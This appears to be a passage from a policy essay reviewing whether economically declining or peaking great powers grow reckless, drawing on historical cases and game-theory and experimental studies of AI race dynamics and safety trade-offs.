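Beckley studied fast-growing powers that slowed down. To show that slowing makes them more dangerous, one would also need to know how often such powers expand while still booming, and Japan's early wars suggest they often do. The definition of expansion is also broad, and if buying foreign companies and invading China both count, a great power could hardly avoid it. Beckley answers that all peaking powers expand in some way, and that markets and state control determine how. This narrower claim is more useful, but its evidence is the five powers that had state-dominated economies and turned to force. Three of the five were Russian states, so something particular to Russia could explain much of the pattern.

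Political beliefs also matter, since parties facing the same economy can choose different policies. Beckley notes that in the late-19th-century United States, Republicans favored expansion, while Democrats cut tariffs and naval construction whenever they held power.

The argument about China has a similar problem with timing. Beckley contrasts the "peaceful rise" of the 1990s and early 2000s with the warships, fortified reefs and ship-ramming of the 2010s. Yet China fired missiles into the waters around Taiwan in 1995 and 1996, during its boom. In the 2010s its growth slowed, but its share of world output kept rising. Anyone who believes that countries grow bolder as they grow stronger would also have predicted the naval expansion. Beckley replies that Chinese government documents and statements by members of the elite suggest that economic trouble drove the expansion "at least partly." Growing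 strength could still have been another cause.

Rivals' actions are also hard to separate from the slowdown. Foreign governments have imposed thousands of new trade barriers on Chinese goods since 2008, partly in response to Chinese behavior. Brands and Beckley allow for this by saying a power may peak because its economy slows, because its assertiveness unites its rivals against it, or both. That makes their account more realistic but harder to test, since a hostile coalition could produce aggression without any slowdown.

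Other critics doubt that a slowing China is more dangerous. Drezner, in *The Rising Dangers of a Falling China*, quotes the political scientist Erik Gartzke, who argues that a war over China overtaking America becomes less likely if China stops catching up. Drezner thinks both views can be right, because pessimistic leaders may still take risks to prevent further decline even if that particular war is less likely. A review in Responsible Statecraft (2022) of Brands and Beckley's 2022 book, *Danger Zone*, welcomed the attention to a plateauing China but called the comparison with 1914 and 1941 the part most open to challenge.

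### Has China peaked?

On official figures, China does not meet Beckley's test for a slowing power. Its growth averaged 8.3 percent a year in 2008–17, so it would have to average less than about 4.2 percent in 2018–27 to qualify. The average so far is higher, even including the weak pandemic years. Beckley distrusts the official figures and cites economists who put the true rate for 2019 at about half the reported 6 percent. If growth averaged 3 percent a year, China would easily meet the test, unless the figures for 2008–17 were inflated just as much.

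Writers have announced China's peak every few years for decades and have been wrong so far, according to GZERO Media's *Has China’s power peaked?*. Its author, Ian Bremmer, weighs both sides and concludes "not so fast." Bland (2026), in *How China can muddle through to superpower status*, reports that experts think China could have no equal by 2036 despite its structural problems. The disagreement is partly about what to measure. In October 2026, Brookings' *Is China’s economy broken?* asked why growth was slowing despite rapid technological breakthroughs and dominance in manufacturing. Such a country may be peaking in output while still rising in technology.

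Beckley's mechanism also works only if leaders believe that time is against them. Wu (2026) writes in *American Power* that Chinese strategists are again debating whether American power is in irreversible decline. An official in Beijing who believes the decline is irreversible has a reason to be patient, even if Chinese growth is disappointing.

### Beckley's later view

Beckley (2025) extends the argument from China to the whole world in *The Stagnant Order and the End of Rising Powers*, and argues that no country is now rising fast enough to overturn the balance of power. China is peaking, while Japan, Russia and Europe stalled more than a decade ago. India has a young population but too few skilled workers, and the United States has serious troubles but is still ahead.

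In the near term, Beckley still expects stagnating powers to arm themselves and covet lost territory, as Russia has in Ukraine and China might in Taiwan. The long-term outlook is more hopeful than in the earlier work. Without new challengers, the world may escape the wars that rising powers have set off about once a generation. Beckley borrows the political scientist Mark Haas's idea of a "geriatric peace," in which old societies fight less because they have fewer recruits, heavier welfare costs and more cautious voters. The median age in the major powers was in the mid-20s before the First World War and is now above 40 in all of them except the United States, where it is just under 40.

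Beckley's argument now includes two effects of aging. In *Desperate Times*, aging made China more dangerous by shortening the time it had left to act. In the 2025 article, aging also weakens the appetite for war. These effects are compatible only if the danger comes first and the calm later, and Beckley does not say when that change would happen. In the 2026 interview, Beckley said the era without rising powers could bring either danger or calm, but still called China "a massive threat."

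*Desperate Times* predicted that competition would be sharpest in the 2020s, and it reported that Pentagon commanders feared an assault on Taiwan by the middle of the decade. No assault had come by then. The decade is not over, but even a government that thinks time is short needs an army it trusts, and Nye and Sun (2026), in *Strategic Stability and the Rebuilding of Xi's Military*, suggest that this may be an awkward moment for Beijing to have its forces tested.

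### What the view implies for AI

A government that thinks it is running out of time to act has a reason to see AI as a way to restart growth. Slowing powers tend to "pump more money into strategic industries and the military," Beckley told Tufts Now, and *Desperate Times* includes AI among the sectors that China is trying to dominate. Such a government also loses more by delaying, because a year of safety testing uses up a third of its time if it believes it has three years to act, compared with a tenth if it believes it has ten.

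The step from investing more in AI to accepting more danger from it is an inference. In *Desperate Times* and *The Stagnant Order*, Beckley discusses AI as a strategic industry, a surveillance tool and a possible source of growth, but does not argue that slowing powers lower their safety standards for it. Brands told the podcast Democracy Paradox that countries that fear they are peaking are "inclined to take the biggest risks," but he was talking about great powers in general.

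The inference holds only if leaders expect AI to revive growth soon and safety rules slow AI enough to matter. In the 2025 article, Beckley notes that most economists expected AI to add only about one percentage point a year to growth, and warns that large productivity gains may take decades. AI has advanced a great deal since then, and leaders may be more hopeful than Beckley was.

The other half of Beckley's pattern, repression at home, could lead to stricter control of AI, because a government afraid of unrest will want to supervise any system that talks to millions of its citizens. Brands and Beckley report that new regulations erased more than $1 trillion from the market value of China's leading technology companies while the economy was slowing. Beijing put political control ahead of growth there. But political control doesn't guarantee safety, since a state can censor what a chatbot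 tells people about the Tiananmen Square massacre without testing whether the system could help someone make a weapon.

Copeland's theory implies that the government most tempted to skip safety tests would be one that is strong in AI today and expects to lose that strength permanently, whatever its economic growth rate. That could be the United States, if its officials became convinced that China was about to overtake it.

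## The view that decline makes governments cautious or hostile to new technology

Beckley's dangerous powers were fast-growing countries whose growth slowed. In *Graceful Decline?* (2011), MacDonald and Parent instead studied great powers that others had overtaken, and found that most became more careful. These powers usually retrenched, which might mean bringing troops home, leaving a region's defense to an ally or settling an old quarrel.

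### How overtaken powers behaved

MacDonald and Parent ranked the great powers by their share of world output. They counted a power as in acute relative decline if it lost a place in the ranking for at least five years. The Belfer Center's *Resurrecting Retrenchment*, MacDonald and Parent's own summary of the study, lists 18 such cases since 1870. Between 11 and 15 of these powers retrenched, and the faster a country fell, the more it cut. Democracies and autocracies retrenched about equally often.

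Over five years, the declining powers reduced their military personnel by 0.8 percent on average, while other great powers added 2.1 percent. Military spending rose by 2.2 percent in the declining powers and 8.4 percent in the others, so retrenchment often meant slower budget growth rather than a cut. Declining powers were also 26 percent less likely than the average great power to start a dispute with another state. War broke out around the time the declining power was overtaken in at most four of the 18 cases.

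Six of the 15 retrenching powers later regained their rank, and none of the three other powers did. MacDonald and Parent treat this as evidence that retrenchment works, but three powers make a small comparison group. If retrenchment had made no difference and the six recoveries had fallen at random among the 18 cases, there would still have been about a 27 percent chance that none of those three recovered.

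A larger problem is that relying on output figures excludes relevant cases. MacDonald and Parent's 2018 book, *Twilight of the Titans*, reduces the list to 16 cases, none of them American or Chinese. Zelikow's review of the book, *Decline or Renewal?* (2019), points out that this leaves out two Chinese disasters. During the Great Leap Forward of 1958–62, when tens of millions of people were starving, China broke with the Soviet Union and attacked India. But after the chaos of the Cultural Revolution, it retrenched and sought better relations with the United States. Zelikow still accepts the book's main argument and thinks a longer list of cases would support it.

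Zelikow also warns that a successful recovery can be more dangerous than decline. After a lost war with Japan and a revolution in 1904–05, Russia gave up its ambitions in East Asia, made peace with Britain and rebuilt its economy. By 1914 its ministers felt strong enough to refuse another retreat in the Balkans, and that confidence helped cause the First World War.

In today's AI race, the finding applies more to the United States than to China. At purchasing power parity, China's economy overtook that of the United States in 2017 and has stayed ahead, so the United States now fits MacDonald and Parent's definition of decline, though it does not at market exchange rates. China's growth has slowed, but the country has not fallen in rank. MacDonald and Parent's evidence is therefore a reason to expect restraint from Washington, but it offers little basis for predicting what Beijing will do.

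### Gorbachev's turn to arms control

The Soviet Union of the 1980s is the best-known case of a declining power that accepted limits on a dangerous technology. In January 1986 its leader, Mikhail Gorbachev, proposed abolishing nuclear weapons by 2000. According to the National Security Archive (2016), a research group that publishes declassified documents, many American officials dismissed the proposal as propaganda, but President Ronald Reagan welcomed the idea. The two leaders met in Reykjavik that October.

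Holloway's *The Soviet Preparation for Reykjavik* describes how Gorbachev settled on an offer to Reagan. A marshal and two diplomats drafted cautious instructions. Anatoly Chernyaev, Gorbachev's foreign policy adviser, thought the draft would not impress Reagan, and suggested halving long-range weapons and removing all medium-range missiles from Europe. Gorbachev rejected the draft and took most of Chernyaev's advice. He told the Politburo that without a bold offer, the Soviet Union would be drawn into "an arms race that is beyond our strength."

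The Reykjavik meeting ended without a deal, but in 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty eliminating their land-based medium-range missiles. In December 1988, Gorbachev announced that Soviet troops would leave parts of Eastern Europe without asking for anything in return (National Security Archive, 2018). In *Theses Prepared for Gorbachev's Report to the Defense Council* (1989), Chernyaev wrote that the military buildup had added little to the country's security and badly damaged its economy.

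Scholars disagree about how much of this turn the economy explains. Brooks and Wohlforth argue in *Power, Globalization, and the End of the Cold War* (2000) that the economic pressure was much heavier than earlier accounts assumed. They emphasize Soviet hard-liners, who knew about the economic trouble but resisted Western ideas. If even they accepted retrenchment, new ideas were probably not the main cause. Trachtenberg, in *The Soviet Economic Decline and Great Power Politics*, discusses evidence that retrenchment began before Gorbachev took power in 1985. On this account, Soviet leaders had already capped the growth of military spending, and in 1980–81 they ruled out invading Poland because they thought it was beyond their means.

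English replies in *Power, Ideas, and New Evidence on the Cold War's End* that Brooks and Wohlforth neglect the "new thinkers" around Gorbachev. In *Gorbachev's Nuclear Learning*, Zubok describes Gorbachev as morally revolted by nuclear weapons. Gorbachev also denied acting from weakness. In a record from after Reykjavik, published by the National Security Archive, he said the Americans were wrong to believe that an arms race could exhaust the Soviet Union. He had an obvious reason to say this even if he did not believe it.

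Economic trouble probably explains why the Soviet Union wanted to spend less. Gorbachev's beliefs help explain why he offered so much, since his predecessors faced similar trouble and made no comparable offer.

This evidence applies only partly to frontier AI. Nuclear arms control saved the Soviet state money because the state paid for the weapons. Private companies pay for most frontier AI development, so a government short of money would save little by slowing it down. The government might instead save a small amount by cutting the budget of the public body that tests AI systems.

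### Why threatened rulers block new technology

Acemoglu and Robinson (2006) argue in *Economic Backwardness in Political Perspective* that rulers often keep out new technology because it can weaken their hold on power, even though they could tax the richer economy it would create. The technology may make rivals wealthy, or bring workers together in cities where they can organize. Nobody can credibly promise to compensate rulers once they have lost power, so they may prefer to stay in charge of a poorer country.

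In the model, a new technology multiplies output by α, which is greater than 1. Citizens then decide whether to replace the ruler, at a random cost. The ruler's built-in advantage, μ, is the average cost of removing a ruler who has allowed the technology. For a ruler who has blocked it, the average cost is γμ, where γ is at least 1. A large γ means the technology would destroy much of the ruler's advantage.

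A ruler who allows the technology stays in power with probability ½ + μ. A ruler who blocks it stays with probability ½ + γμ − (α − 1). The last term appears because citizens can get the extra output, α − 1, by installing a new ruler, who always adopts the technology in the model. Neither probability can fall below 0 or rise above 1. With both kept within those limits, the ruler allows the technology if

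α(½ + μ) ≥ ½ + γμ − (α − 1)

The left side includes the factor α because a ruler who survives can tax a larger economy. The table shows an invented case in which the technology raises output by 10 percent (α = 1.1) and blocking it doubles the ruler's advantage (γ = 2).

| Ruler's advantage (μ) | Chance of staying if the ruler allows it | Chance of staying if the ruler blocks it | Payoff from allowing | Payoff from blocking | Choice |
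|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.55 | 0.40 | Allow |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.90 | 0.83 | 0.90 | Block |
| 0.50 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.10 | 1.00 | Allow |

The ruler with no advantage has nothing for the technology to destroy, and citizens will punish a ruler who keeps them poor. The ruler with μ at 0.50 loses some advantage but still has more than enough. Only the ruler in the middle has an advantage that is both useful and easy to lose. In this example, rulers block the technology when μ is between about 0.17 and 0.41.

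The effect of an economic slowdown therefore depends on how secure the ruler was beforehand, and can't be predicted from the decline alone. If disappointed citizens become more willing to remove their ruler, μ falls. A fall from 0.50 to 0.25 turns a ruler who welcomed the technology into one who blocks it, but a further fall to 0.05 makes the ruler welcome it again.

Acemoglu and Robinson illustrate the argument with 19th-century railways. Russia built only one line under Nicholas I (1825–1855) because officials feared that industry would bring revolutionary workers into the cities. The Austrian emperor Francis I turned down a steam railroad "lest revolution might come into the country." British landowners also dominated politics, but the House of Lords protected their position, and they did not resist industrialization.

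Russia changed course after losing the Crimean War in 1856. Alexander II built railways and freed the serfs, apparently because backwardness had left the country open to attack. Japan's leaders also changed course after an American fleet arrived in 1853. Acemoglu and Robinson add the fear of attack to their model by letting a more advanced country invade. The invasion is more likely to succeed if the ruler has blocked the new technology, which makes blocking less attractive. They call their reading of the history speculative, and their model allows a second possible explanation for the Russian case, because the defeat also weakened the tsar at home.

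A ruler who blocked AI for these reasons would be trying to stay in power rather than to make AI safe. Francis I worried about railways because he feared revolution, not train crashes. Keeping a technology out does prevent its accidents, but a ruler with this motive would not object to a dangerous AI system that left the government's power intact. The same concern for order could explain why Chinese officials fear job losses from AI.

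### When AI strengthens the ruler

In Acemoglu and Robinson's model, a new technology can win a ruler support by raising output, but it never adds to the ruler's built-in advantage. Some kinds of AI may add to that advantage by helping the police control unrest. In *AI-tocracy*, Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) studied facial recognition in China. They collected 9,267 reports of local protests, demands and threats from 2014 to 2020, and searched about 3 million government contracts from 2013 to 2019 for purchases from facial-recognition companies.

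They then compared each prefecture (an administrative area below the province) with itself over time, after removing changes common to the whole country. When unrest in a prefecture was one standard deviation higher, its police and other security agencies bought about 0.20 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI in the next quarter. That means about 18 more incidents were followed by roughly 0.7 more contracts, compared with an average of 1.7 contracts per prefecture each quarter. Purchases were only slightly higher before the unrest, so the agencies seem to have been responding to the unrest.

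Something else, such as rapid local growth, might have caused both the unrest and the purchases. Beraja and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis using only the unrest that local weather helped to predict. They reasoned that a thunderstorm can keep people off the streets but does not directly lead the police to buy software. The estimated effect rose to between 0.35 and 0.38. Weather can also affect incomes and tax revenue, but controlling for both barely changed the result.

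The purchases also seem to have curbed unrest, since weather that usually encouraged it had less effect in prefectures that had already bought more of the technology. Two years after their first security contract from an area with recent unrest, companies were producing about 49 percent more software than before, including products for private customers.

These results weaken the idea that threatened rulers will be hostile to AI in general. Police departments under pressure wanted more of it. But they bought finished products for a narrow purpose, and a facial-recognition camera cannot escape its developer or help someone design a weapon. Beraja and colleagues did not study decisions to relax precautions on frontier systems. Buying cameras and relaxing precautions may even come from opposite motives, since an official who buys cameras is trying to make the future more predictable. (The "frontier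 innovation" in their paper means new software products, most of them modest improvements.)

Surveillance harms the people being watched, but that harm is different from the loss of control over AI. The study could still matter indirectly for frontier safety, because security contracts help build an AI industry that a government may later be reluctant to restrain.

### Falling back on routine

The arguments so far depend on leaders calculating their interests. Psychologists and management scholars offer another reason to doubt that threatened governments gamble. In *Threat Rigidity Effects in Organizational Behavior*, Staw, Sandelands and Dutton (1981) argue that individuals, groups and organizations all become rigid under threat. Amabile and Conti (1999), who applied the theory to a company that was cutting staff, explain that a threat in this theory is an outside event that people expect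 to harm their vital interests.

According to the theory, threatened people pay attention to fewer sources of information, and a smaller group at the top makes the decisions. Both changes push an organization toward the response it knows best. Staw and colleagues based the argument on earlier research, such as experiments on stress, and collected no new data. More than four decades later, *Old Habits Die Hard* (DeBode and Mazzei, 2025) reviewed the work that followed and still called for research on which threats produce rigidity and under what conditions.

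The organization theorists James March and Zur Shapira proposed that people's willingness to take risks depends on two reference points, a target they hope to reach and a survival point below which they are ruined. People take more risks when they are short of the target and thinking about it, they argued, but become careful when they are close to ruin and thinking about survival. Ross (2021) tested the idea in four randomized studies in *Aspirations or survival*. In the first, participants who focused on a target were more likely to choose a risky option when they were below it than when they were above it.

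For March and Shapira, how much risk leaders take depends on what they are paying attention to. Suppose a government has promised 5 percent growth and believes its banks would fail if growth dropped below 1 percent. At 4 percent, its leaders think about the broken promise and might relax an AI rule in the hope of making up the difference. At 1.5 percent, they think about the banks and avoid anything that could cause a panic. An observer can seldom know in advance which concern will have their attention. Goemans and Fey's insecure leader behaves differently, because a leader who will almost certainly lose power has nothing left to protect.

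Rigidity is also different from caution about AI. A threat may lead a government to keep doing what it already does, whether that is requiring thorough tests or leaving AI companies alone. If frightened leaders listen to fewer people, they may not hear from the experts who have noticed that the government's old tests no longer work.

### Retrenching abroad while gambling on technology

MacDonald and Parent's evidence concerns armies, alliances and disputes. A state can cut back on all three and still take risks with technology, because technology might provide power for less money. A government that can no longer afford large garrisons overseas may hope that better weapons, or AI systems that do the work of many analysts and soldiers, will make up for them. Parham (2024) considers it a prudent use of retrenchment for a great power to withdraw troops to concentrate on innovation.

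There is some historical evidence that governments keep pursuing new military technology when they are worried about weakness. Zelikow observes that the American defense establishment was more innovative in the 1970s and 1980s, when it was worried about its weakness after Vietnam, than in the 1990s, after its victory in the Gulf War. The Soviet papers that Holloway published show a government still working on advanced weapons as it prepared to offer deep arms cuts. Since 1980 the Soviet Union had carried out five underground tests for X-ray lasers powered by nuclear explosions, and it had postponed three more because of its own moratorium on testing. One background paper suggested that if Washington refused to join the moratorium, Moscow could propose a ban that would start a year or two later and test on a faster schedule in the meantime to catch up.

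But the same paper noted that a joint ban would stop both countries from fully developing such weapons, and Gorbachev went to Reykjavik to seek limits. A government can also invest in new technology without being careless with it. Neither Zelikow nor Holloway reports that officials lowered safety standards to save money or time.

For frontier AI, though, lowering standards may be the cheapest option for a government that is cutting back. Unlike a new missile program, which takes years of public spending, waiving a safety test costs the government nothing at first, and private companies pay for the research that follows.

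## The view that position in the race matters more than the economy

A government may also cut back on AI safety because a rival is just ahead or close behind, regardless of how fast its own economy is growing. This view rests mostly on game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) introduced the model that later work extends.

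### A model in which teams trade safety for speed

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI system. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum, µ, and then chooses a safety level between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's system works with a probability equal to its safety level and otherwise causes a disaster, so a safety level of 0.7 means a 30 percent chance of disaster.

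Success is worth 1 to the winner, and a disaster is worth 0 to everyone. If a rival succeeds, a team gets 1 − e, where e is enmity. When e is 0 the team doesn't care who wins, and when e is 1 a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capability, the leader is 0.3 ahead, and enmity is 0.5. If the leader chooses a safety level of 0.6, the laggard can accept defeat, which is worth 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3, or win by cutting its own safety to just below 0.3, which is worth just under 0.3. It therefore has no reason to cut. If the leader chose a higher safety level, the laggard would do better by overtaking. In general, the leader's safety level equals its lead divided by enmity, up to a maximum of 1. With a lead of only 0.1, the leader's safety level falls to 0.2 and a disaster becomes 80 percent likely, and with no lead, neither team takes any precautions.

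Wealth doesn't appear in that rule, so two rich teams would take the same risks as two poor ones if the gap and the enmity were the same.

The danger also depends on how many teams compete, how much they know and how large µ is. When µ is large, teams differ so much in capability that skimping on safety seldom changes who wins. The table gives the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas. Each later row changes one thing from the first.

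| Case | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Everyone knows all capabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 1, µ = 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| Enmity of 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| Five teams | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| µ = 2 | 0% | 33% | 42% |

In every row of the table, the race is safest when teams don't know how capable they are or how close they are to their rivals. A team that knows it is weak cuts safety to compensate, and teams that know they are close cut safety to stay ahead.

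### Close rivals and distant ones

In this first model, the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck to a race between two states. A higher score makes a state more likely to win but doesn't guarantee it. How much more likely depends on a number called decisiveness. If one state's score is 0.2 higher, its chance of winning is 55 percent when decisiveness is 1 and 98 percent when it is 20. More decisive races are usually more dangerous, because a small cut in safety raises a state's chance of winning by more.

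States that learn each other's capability may find that they are far apart and compete less, or that they are close and cut safety drastically. The first effect is stronger unless the race is very decisive, so openness usually reduces the danger compared with a race where each state knows only its own capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues cite the Manhattan Project as an example of how uncertainty can do harm. Some of its physicists feared that a nuclear explosion might ignite the atmosphere, but the United States pressed on, partly because it didn't know how far Germany had got.

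In the model in *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022), a laggard that is far behind, or only moderately hostile to the leader, doesn't use a risky technology unless it catches up. A capable laggard facing a bitter rival cuts corners on safety for a chance at the lead. The danger to everyone then falls if the laggard catches up, whereas in the earlier model an even race between informed teams is always the most dangerous kind.

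In both models, a close race between enemies is dangerous, but they differ on whether a small gap is more dangerous than none. They also suggest that a leader could get a laggard to take less risk by giving it something. *The IAEA Solution* (Stafford and Trager, 2022) analyzes pacts in which the laggard gives up one technology and the leader shares other discoveries in return.

### An experiment on falling behind

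In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) had each participant play a company in a simple race against another participant's company. They recruited 471 people through Prolific, an online platform, and analyzed the choices of 338. Most of the others ran out of time or failed a comprehension test. The average age was 28.5, and 44 percent were South African.

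In every round, both players chose Safe or Unsafe at the same time. Safe moved a player forward 1 step and Unsafe 1.5. Unsafe also earned more in that round. Two players who both chose Safe earned 1 unit each, and two who both chose Unsafe earned 2 each. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player earned 2.4 and the Safe player 0.6. The race lasted at least five rounds, and from the fifth round on it had a 20 percent chance of ending after each one. The player who had moved furthest won 100 units, worth £2, and tied players split the prize.

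Choosing Unsafe also created a risk of a setback, which wiped out everything the player had earned in the race. Only players who won or tied faced this risk. It equaled the share of rounds in which the player had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. With a maximum of 60 percent, for example, a player who won after choosing Unsafe in six of nine rounds had a 40 percent chance of losing everything.

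| Maximum risk | Participants | Average share of Unsafe choices |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 97 | 64% |
| 60% | 105 | 56% |
| 90% | 136 | 56% |

Players chose Unsafe more than half the time even when the maximum risk was 90 percent. One reason may be that a single Unsafe choice could decide the race at a much lower risk. Against an opponent who played Safe for nine rounds, one Unsafe choice turned a tie into a win at a 10 percent risk and raised a player's expected earnings from 59 units to about 99.

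Cohen's d measures the difference between two averages relative to how much individuals vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. Cohen's d was 0.34 between the 10 and 60 percent groups, 0.32 between the 10 and 90 percent groups, and −0.03 between the 60 and 90 percent groups. Before collecting the data, Fernández Domingos and Han predicted that people would play more safely at 90 percent than at 60, and that people's taste for risk, measured in a separate gambling task, would affect their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

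The researchers added the 10 percent group later and ran the three groups at different times. South Africans made up 69 percent of the 10 percent group but only 23 percent of the 60 percent group, so the difference between those groups may partly reflect who took part. When the analysis controlled for nationality, age, sex and taste for risk, the maximum risk had no statistically significant effect.

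The opponent's last move predicted behavior much better. Among players who had just chosen Safe and were roughly level, the odds of choosing Unsafe next were almost twice as high if the opponent had just chosen Unsafe.

The evidence about falling behind, which gave the paper its title, is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, each step a player was behind raised the odds of choosing Unsafe by about a third in one version of the analysis and by about a quarter in another, which left out each player's first choice. If position had no real effect, results at least this strong would appear about 5 percent of the time in the first version and 11 percent in the second. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe, the estimated pattern was the opposite, with those further ahead more likely to choose it again. A simpler analysis that averaged over all these situations showed no sign that players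 who were behind took more risks.

Fernández Domingos and Han looked at position only after their main predictions had failed. They also warn that each player's position depends on earlier choices, so these links may not be causal. The experiment better supports the idea that people copy a reckless rival than the idea that being behind makes them reckless.

The experiment does not test economic decline. Both players started with the same resources, and neither's income shrank or stopped growing. A player could fall behind in the race, but so can a country with a booming economy. The players also represented companies, with no voters or generals to satisfy. A setback hurt only the player who had taken the risk, while an AI disaster could hurt everyone.

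More realistic games provide less rigorous evidence. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws on 43 sessions of a role-playing game about governments and AI companies. Players running companies often stressed safety when talking to governments but gave it less priority in private. The losing side often used military action to stop the winner from deploying its most powerful system. These observations are three facilitators' recollections, not measurements, but they suggest that a country losing an AI race has dangerous options besides cutting safety.

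### Where the economy enters

In race models, the economy matters mainly through its effect on a country's capability. Emery-Xu and colleagues suggest treating capability as the result of attributes such as GDP and military spending. Economic decline would then weaken a country's position in the race, and that position would determine how much risk it takes. But these models fix the value of winning and losing in advance, so they leave out the possibility that a country with a failing economy has less to lose by gambling.

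A simple calculation can include both effects. Its numbers are invented for illustration. Suppose that racing ends in disaster with probability r. If there is no disaster, the state wins with probability p and otherwise loses. Victory is worth 100, defeat 20 and disaster 0, the same proportions as in Armstrong and colleagues' model when enmity is 0.8. Racing is then worth (1 − r) × (100p + 20(1 − p)) on average. The state races if this is more than V, the value of staying out, so the highest risk it will accept is

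r* = 1 − V / (100p + 20(1 − p))

| Situation | Value of staying out (V) | Chance of winning (p) | Highest acceptable risk (r*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy economy | 50 | 0.50 | 17% |
| Decline hurts only the present | 40 | 0.50 | 33% |
| Decline slightly lowers the chance of winning too | 40 | 0.35 | 17% |
| Decline greatly lowers the chance of winning too | 40 | 0.30 | 9% |

If decline makes staying out of the race worse but doesn't change the chance of winning, the risk of disaster that the state will accept doubles. If decline also cuts the chance of winning to 30 percent, the state accepts less risk than it did when its economy was healthy. The two effects cancel out when the chance of winning falls to 35 percent. At that point, the value of staying out and the value of a race without a disaster have both fallen by a fifth.

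The direction of the effect therefore depends on whether decline hurts the present more than it hurts the chance of winning. A housing slump that leaves the leading AI companies with plenty of chips and researchers would make a government bolder. Chinese leaders who are confident in their country's technology may see their own slowdown this way. A fiscal crisis that drives AI researchers abroad would make a government more cautious. V also includes what a government expects in later years, so one that foresees decline, like the peaking powers Beckley describes, could accept more risk before its economy shrinks.

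### Rivals who race whatever happens

The calculation assumes that a state can avoid disaster by staying out of the race. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (Tan, 2026) instead assumes that a rival is already racing and that a failed system would ruin both countries equally, whichever one released it. A country would then suffer the same harm from a failure whether it led or followed, so that harm doesn't affect its choice between the two.

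Suppose that releasing a system costs 10, that it is safe half the time, that the winner takes the whole prize and that each side loses 100 in a disaster. A country does better by leading than by following if the prize is worth more than 20, but releasing the system has a positive expected value only if the prize is worth more than 120. Tan calls the range in between the "suicide region", because countries in it race even though they expect a net loss. If each side would lose 1,000 in a disaster, the region extends from 20 to 1,020, so a worse disaster widens it without deterring either side.

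Today's economy also has no effect on the choice in the earlier calculation if the rival will race anyway and disaster is equally likely whatever the state does. Staying out is then worth (1 − r) × 20, and racing, at even odds of winning, is worth (1 − r) × 60, which is three times as much at any level of risk.

That result holds only if holding back does not make a disaster less likely. When holding back does reduce the risk, the size of the disaster matters again. For example, if the rival racing alone would cause a disaster 10 percent of the time, staying out is worth 0.9 × 20 = 18, and the state would accept a total risk of up to 70 percent to compete. If a disaster is worth −200 rather than 0, because it would be far worse than defeat, the limit falls to 24 percent.

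Tan also considers a government that believes its systems are safer than its rival's. That government has more reason to win the race if the possible disaster is worse. By the same formula, a trailing government that could win only by being more careless than the leader has an extra reason to hold back.

Tan contrasts this model with one by Abraham, Kavner and Moon at RAND, an American research organization, in which mutual restraint can last if the expected harm from an uncontrolled system exceeds the advantage of being first. The RAND model describes countries choosing whether to start a race, while Tan's describes countries already in one. Which model is more accurate depends on whether the American and Chinese governments each still believe that their own restraint could change what the other does.

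### When self-interest favors a pause

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, also allow for a disaster to be worse than defeat, and find that two selfish states may both prefer to pause. In their model, each state either races toward superintelligence or pauses to make its work as safe as possible. A state that pauses can still win, but its chances are lower if the other races. If a racing state wins, it has a 15 percent chance of losing control of its system, in which case everyone suffers.

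The table applies their formulas to a winner-take-all race with a fairly uncertain outcome. It shows how bad a loss of control must be, as a multiple of the value of a safe victory, before a state prefers to pause. In this race, the leader would win 80 percent of the time if both states made the same choice.

| State | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Either state in a level race | 0.8 | 2.2 |
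| Leader | At any cost | 0.3 |
| Laggard | 1.8 | 4.1 |

If a loss of control is as bad for a state as a safe victory is good, the leader pauses and the laggard races, a situation Roussel and colleagues call "Subversion". If neither state is ahead and the harm from losing control is the same, each would pause if it trusted the other to pause, and race if it didn't.

The laggard is harder to persuade to pause because it gains more from racing and adds less danger. If it races while the leader pauses, its chance of winning rises from 20 to about 35 percent. Its carelessness causes a disaster only if it wins, so it adds only about a 5 percent chance of disaster. If the leader races while the laggard pauses, the leader's chance of winning rises from 80 to 89 percent, and it creates a 13 percent chance of disaster.

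Roussel and colleagues include GDP in the gap between the two states, so in their model an economic decline that pushed a laggard further back would make it less willing to pause. In the earlier calculation, a lower chance of winning made a state more cautious, because the danger of racing was the same whoever won. The models give different results for struggling laggards, and much of the difference depends on whose carelessness would cause the disaster. If the main danger is a distant laggard's own system, the laggard can race at little risk until it gets close to winning, but if its participation makes the leader careless too, it faces the full danger with little chance of winning.

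The case for a pause also depends on what governments believe. Roussel and colleagues argue that governments increasingly fear a loss of control, and cite expert warnings, opinion polls and the AI safety institutes that several countries have founded since 2023. But a government gives up much less by founding an institute than by stopping development, so the institutes are weak evidence that governments would pause. The model also treats each country as a single actor. Its authors acknowledge that a party facing an American presidential election may prefer a short-term success to the country's long-term interest, much like the insecure leader in Goemans and Fey's theory.

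### Whether safety slows a competitor

All these models are based on the assumption that safety reduces speed. In the models by Armstrong and colleagues and by Emery-Xu and colleagues, each unit of safety reduces performance by one unit. If safety reduced speed only slightly, a country could keep its place in the race without accepting much more danger, and its economic troubles would matter less.

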